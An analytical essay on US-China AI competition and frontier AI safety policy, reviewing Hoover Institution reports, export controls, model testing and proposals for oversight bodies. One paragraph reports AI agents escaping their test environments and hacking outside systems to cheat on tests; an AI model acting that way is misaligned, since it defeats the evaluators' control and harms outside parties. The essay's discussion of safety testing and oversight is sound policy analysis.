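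Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's staff were experienced is partly right. The median author in DeepSeek's core group of 31 had 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 authors listed on a report about OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most committed contributors with OpenAI's whole list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, below OpenAI's. Some of them were not researchers. The V3 paper's 197 authors included 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

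### The case for federal research money

The co-chairs begin their argument about funding with the long decline in federal spending on research and development (R&D), which fell from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 per cent in 2016. The 1964 figure is unusually high because spending on the Moon programme was near its peak, and the 2016 figure is now ten years old. Total American R&D spending has not collapsed. *America's STEM Talent Pipelines Are Under Strain*, Agarwal's article for the Association of American Universities, puts it at about $1.009 trillion in 2024, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. Business accounts for most of that spending.

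The co-chairs accept that business now spends far more than the government, but do not think it can replace public funding. Investors reasonably want a return, so they favour work that will pay off soon. Basic research can take decades and often fails. Its successes include the internet, magnetic resonance imaging and GPS, and Google grew out of a federal grant to Stanford professors studying digital libraries in 1993. These examples support the claim that companies would have been unlikely to pay for the early work, but they do not show how much the next billion dollars would produce.

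The United States still spends more on basic research than China does, but Chinese spending is rising six times as fast. Extending the 2012–2024 trend, the co-chairs project that China will overtake the United States by the end of the decade. Growth from a low base often slows, which would delay the crossover. But the co-chairs also left out the Trump administration's proposed cuts for fiscal year 2026, which would bring the crossover forward.

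Universities have a particular problem in AI because they cannot afford the computing power. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would use its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million. Meta planned to buy 350,000 of the same chips, more than a thousand times as many, by the end of the year for about $10 billion.

The co-chairs worry that commercial interests will therefore decide what researchers study, and that few people outside the companies will be able to look for weaknesses in the most powerful models. Researchers tend to go where the computing power is. More than 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from American universities went into industry in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation. Open-weight models, some of the best of which come from China, ease the problem somewhat because a university can study one without paying to train it.

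In a video for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist there, recommended national computing infrastructure for universities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who is sceptical of much American talk about a race, asked Congress for something similar. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) called existing federal support fragmented and wanted a larger programme for researchers outside companies.

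### DeepSeek and frontier bias

The co-chairs also use DeepSeek as their example of frontier bias, the habit of watching only the most advanced technology. DeepSeek's engineers designed its V3 model to use less computing power. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a technique called *mixture of experts*.

DeepSeek is an imperfect example, though. The $6 million figure covered only V3's final training run, and outside experts put the real computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. R1 also performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks, so even an official who watched only the frontier should have noticed it.

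Cheap Chinese models have spread widely. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Export controls and cooperation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Zegart and Johnston write that export controls and spending on computing cannot by themselves meet the challenge of China's talent, and in a summary of the study they call the competition for talent the harder problem. They do not ask the government to lift the controls. Rice's position is less clear, because the foreword she signed does not mention chip controls and the review's AI chapter takes no side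 on them.

Chan's evidence partly supports Zegart. He told Congress that controls had slowed China by making large-scale computing harder to get, but had also pushed it to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chan would keep the controls and put most of the effort into strengthening American AI.

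Rice and Zegart also want some cooperation with China. The foreword warns against naivety about Chinese espionage, but the co-chairs call scientific cooperation "essential" for reducing shared dangers, such as an accident involving AI in nuclear command or a conflict in space. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, when American and Soviet scientists and policymakers worked together on arms control and safety measures while each side aimed missiles at the other's cities.

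The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on safety, but AI is harder for governments to control. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could count them, while private companies build the leading AI models and anyone can copy an open-weight one. Chan still suggests common safety protocols and a channel for rivals to warn each other about suspicious use. President Trump and President Xi were expected to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

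### Is there a race?

Liu and Widder doubt that the race is as real as politicians suppose. They compare the alarm over DeepSeek to that over Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Rice and Zegart might not object to the comparison, because Congress responded to Sputnik by funding science education the following year.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares current fears about Chinese AI to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though in fact the United States was. Vagle argues that people who say China would win if America slowed its AI development are misreading China's capabilities in a similar way. This criticism applies more to Rice than to Zegart, because Rice warned in 2023 against accepting limits that adversaries would not. The talent study makes a different claim,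 that the American lead is eroding, which could be true even if the lead is still large.

Other critics object to the metaphor of a race. According to an article in Lawfare, an AI race has no finish line, and knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up may help its rivals advance too. Chan thinks China is largely competing in other areas, namely efficiency, adoption, and physical products such as robots and driverless vehicles. Whether China is winning in those areas is also uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict each other.

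American AI models were clearly ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, but not by much. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited assessments that put open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. In November the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, an article in Hoover's online magazine, Freedom Frequency.

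The gap in computing is much larger. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. Chan told Congress that American data centres were deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that a lack of money, as well as export controls, held Chinese companies back. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

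These figures complicate Zegart's emphasis on talent. If China has excellent researchers and still trails, a shortage of chips is probably holding it back more than a shortage of people. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to American companies partly because they can use far more computing power there. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers, in which case the number of human experts would matter less than it did in 2025.

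Zegart could reply that the United States leads by only a few months despite having seven to nine times the computing power, and that the obvious reason is the skill of Chinese engineers. Copying American models through distillation has also helped them, but Chan told Congress that distillation could not fully explain their progress, and that American researchers recognised many of their innovations as genuine.

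## Proposals on the dangers of frontier AI

More talent and research money would help the United States build better AI, but would not by themselves make it safe. Philip Zelikow, a senior fellow at Hoover, has led two reports on AI safety. He is a historian and former diplomat who ran the staff of the 9/11 Commission and later worked for Rice at the State Department.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) described how the United States and its allies should prepare for enemies with powerful AI. According to the Hoover Institution, co-authors Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny were the presidents of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government. The fourth author was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, who also advises SETR. The second report, *Charting a Course through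 the Storm*, came out on 2 December 2026 and sets an agenda for the following year.

### What enemies might build

The 2024 report asks the government to assess two threats. Hostile people or states could use the most advanced models for cyberattacks, biological weapons or something nobody has foreseen. People could also lose control of a highly capable model that is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Zelikow and his co-authors took no position on how soon AI might match the full range of human abilities. But they thought AI systems might start to speed up their own improvement in 2025, and suggested that governments prepare a "playbook" of options. That date was probably too early, since Anthropic was still warning in June 2026 that such self-improvement might be closer than many people believed, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get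 far*.

Most safety testing checks a company's own product. Zelikow and colleagues argue that this misses what an enemy could train from scratch on its own military or criminal data. Companies have little reason to investigate that because the work would earn them nothing, and they lack the secret intelligence it requires. Governments would therefore need to build models designed to do severe harm and study them under tight security, much as vaccine researchers handle dangerous pathogens. Building these models would also teach intelligence agencies how to recognize when someone else is building one.

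The obvious danger is that someone steals the model. The comparison with pathogens is not very reassuring either, because by the report's own account, attempts to improve oversight of risky biological research have been disappointing.

Most of the money and expertise for testing AI was in a handful of companies, and the four authors saw no prospect of public institutions catching up, so they proposed a partnership between government and the companies. The Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies take part, and even claim Nvidia's chips for defence work, but the authors preferred arrangements under which companies could prosper. In return, companies would accept duties to the public, such as not using government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. They admitted that a government relying on these companies would have an interest in their profits, and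 so might hesitate to punish them.

### Coalition defence

Zelikow and his co-authors wanted allies to assess threats and develop countermeasures together, which they called "coalition defense". AI companies recruit staff from many countries, and the hardware supply chain outside China runs mainly through the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel.

They pictured this cooperation as three circles. A small one would do the secret work, starting from the existing partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes. They would not automatically include Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They thought governments should decide the scope of AI defence on its own merits, rather than adopt the membership of an alliance that grew out of intercepting signals in the Second World War.

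A larger circle would include the countries that produce AI and its hardware. One idea, presented as worth exploring but not endorsed, was for those countries to share the benefits of safe AI with any state that accepted safeguards at home. President Eisenhower offered a similar bargain on nuclear technology in 1953. China could join this circle if it created its own safety institute. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone, as an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was already doing.

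The plan leaves room for the cooperation with China that Rice and Zegart also want, while keeping China out of the most sensitive work. Zelikow and colleagues had little faith in a universal treaty. Washington and Moscow took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. In AI, companies control the technology, and governments had not yet worked out how to deal with them.

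### Testing open-weight models

The report is strictest about open-weight models. It recommends a presumption against releasing a frontier model's weights unless the model has been independently evaluated. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, retrain the model on virology papers, or improve it until it can do things that testers never saw. The report therefore recommends that testers try these alterations before release.

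The authors also insist that governments be able to judge the risks themselves, since "companies should not grade their own homework". An agency must have enough expertise to tell whether a company has tested properly, but it need not repeat every expensive test the company has run.

A presumption against release would bind only developers in countries that adopted it. The report says the world's best open-weight model might already be Chinese, and Chinese models have since overtaken American ones in downloads. If American companies held back, more users might turn to Chinese models. The authors concede that restrictions would slow the spread of dangerous abilities without stopping it, and conclude that governments would then need even more capacity to test for threats and develop defences. This part of their case holds up better, because American testers can download a Chinese open-weight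 model and examine it without permission.

### The agenda for 2027

Two years later, Zelikow wrote *Charting a Course through the Storm* on behalf of a Hoover team, after private workshops with leading companies, governments and outside experts. The team believes there is too little time to wait for a formal system of federal regulation to restore public confidence, according to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*.

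Recent experience supports the team on timing. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called it the best AI safety bill yet but doubted that it would get far. Even after a law passes, putting it into effect can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that Congress had ordered the reporting of serious cyber incidents in 2022, but that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. But states have moved faster. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists measures on frontier AI from California, New York and Illinois.

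The Hoover team distinguishes "vertical" dangers, which come from future rogue models, from "horizontal" dangers, which companies and governments already face, especially in cyberspace. The distinction affects who needs to help address them. Supervising a few leading developers might catch a rogue model, but a criminal can attack a hospital with an older model that anyone can download. A government that watched only the newest models would show what SETR calls frontier bias.

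Some incidents fit both descriptions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, recalled that AI agents had broken out of their test environments during the summer and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. One case involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents had escaped their developer's control, with consequences beyond the company running the test.

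The team's first proposal is an independent nonprofit institute, sponsored by companies, that would quickly pool the best engineering practices and share standards as they evolved. The Hoover Institution says the institute's work must "span the system, not just a few developers", which presumably means including companies that use or host AI agents as well as those that train the models.

In its other proposals, the team calls on the US government to act as it would in a crisis, using existing powers and money. The government would make its pre-deployment review more transparent, quickly build up its own capacity, and set up a joint warning centre to combine information from all domestic and foreign sources. A similar recommendation by the 9/11 Commission led to the National Counterterrorism Center. An AI warning centre would depend more on companies, because the first sign of trouble may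 well appear in their records.

The 2024 report began with the threat from hostile states and recommended that governments lead a long effort with allies, whereas the later one begins with public distrust and dangers already under way and recommends that companies lead on standards. American institutions also changed over this period. In 2024 a few companies were letting the new safety institutes test some models before release, and it was unclear whether the incoming Trump administration would continue the work. The administration kept the American institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by 2026 the government had a broader review system.

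### The government's voluntary review

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The article concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

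Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Rasser wants a middle course, in which the government could, for example, restrict one dangerous capability or delay access for some customers while the developer fixed a fault. The shutdown also matters for the 2024 plan for coalition defence, because allies who depend on American models will want some say before Washington turns those models off.

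Outsiders know little about how the review works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were withholding details. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order also provides for "trusted partners" but sets no criteria for choosing them, so nobody can properly assess who qualifies.

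The Hoover team is therefore right to call for transparency. The government has good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps hackers would be useful to them. It could still publish which models it reviews, what kinds of danger it tests for, how long a review takes and what happens when a model fails. Companies would then know what to expect, and the public could see whether officials had applied the same rules to everyone.

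### Where Rice and Zegart stand

Neither Rice nor Zegart wrote the 2024 report, and Zelikow's later report is not a statement of their views. Rice and Zelikow both belong to the steering committee of the Economic and Security Commons, a Hoover Institution initiative on how America and its partners should adapt to a new era, but this does not show that Rice contributed to either report.

Some of Rice's statements are consistent with the team's proposals, including her remarks in June on the government's lack of testing capacity and the lack of a plan for the day after the September 2001 attacks. A warning centre would not provide such a plan, and the 2024 report treats preparedness as a separate task. It describes the United States as still poorly prepared for biological dangers despite the Covid-19 pandemic. Rice's 2023 warning against regulating too early also fits the team's preference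 for quick voluntary steps.

Zegart, who discussed independent testing with Colin Kahl in October, worries that companies increasingly hold the expertise the government needs. For example, OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders have limited means of checking it without seeing the company's records. If Zegart is right about where the expertise lies, a company-sponsored institute would not be enough, and the government would need its own testers.

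### Whether industry can pay for its own watchdog

An institute that depends on company funding may be reluctant to criticise its sponsors, so the 2024 report's remark about homework could also apply to the institute. Before the Hoover report appeared, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued more generally in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI laboratories need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest.

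The Hoover team answers that the institute would be an independent nonprofit, and that industry must take the lead because the government cannot build a formal system in time. This answer is more convincing for the institute's engineering advice than for its assessments of models. Companies that pay for shared advice on containing AI agents want it to be right, because bad advice could lead to an accident, but a company that pays for an assessment of its own model would prefer a lenient one. The institute could therefore do useful engineering work and leave assessments to the government. If it does assess models, its independence will depend on who appoints its directors, whether it can publish without its sponsors' consent, and whether sponsors can stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

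*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. He chose a stronger model for it, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund that authority, but the law requires most of them to belong, and a federal agency supervises it. The comparison suggests that industry funding is tolerable when members cannot leave and an outside body supervises the regulator.

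The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would avoid company money by having the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as those run by the nonprofit MITRE, as outside assessors of evaluation standards. These centres already do secret work for the government. But the Defense Department wants to use frontier AI, so its assessors would have a different conflict of interest.

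### Voluntary measures and the law

AI executives met President Trump at the White House on 29 September, and a voluntary accord on AI safety followed. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, approves of its safeguards, which include independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, but points out that companies do not have to adopt them. Martin does not expect any pledge to slow companies down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead helps them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they will have.

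The objection is especially awkward for the Hoover institute because the institute is supposed to address horizontal dangers. The careless companies that most need its standards could stay away, though careful ones would probably join.

In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues proposed voluntary guidance first, then international norms, and formal technical standards once the research had matured. Voluntary guidance can have legal force even before Congress acts, because courts often look to expert analyses and industry standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company that followed the guidance would have some protection from lawsuits, but one that released a model after a public institute had found that the model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its benefits could face claims large enough to bankrupt it.

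The threat of a lawsuit might well influence a large American company, but it would do less to restrain a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts, or a small one with nothing to lose. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

Some rival proposals would make oversight compulsory. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set minimum safety standards. The regulator could never lower them, states could set stricter ones, and the plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering the standards would protect them from lobbying, but it could also lock in a requirement that later research showed to be useless.

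Steven Koonin, another Hoover fellow, doubts that regulation of this kind can work well. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but argues that structural features of AI development weaken the usual methods at the global frontier. This objection goes deeper than the Hoover team's concern that regulation is slow, which voluntary measures can address until laws arrive. If Koonin is right, even a well-drafted law would have limited effect. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that independent auditors can check.

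A legal requirement would still need people able to enforce it. OpenAI's blueprint calls for a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release the model anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would be nearly meaningless if the agency were understaffed. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to Transformer. Congress could approve that money before deciding on binding rules, since CAISI would need skilled testers with or without them.
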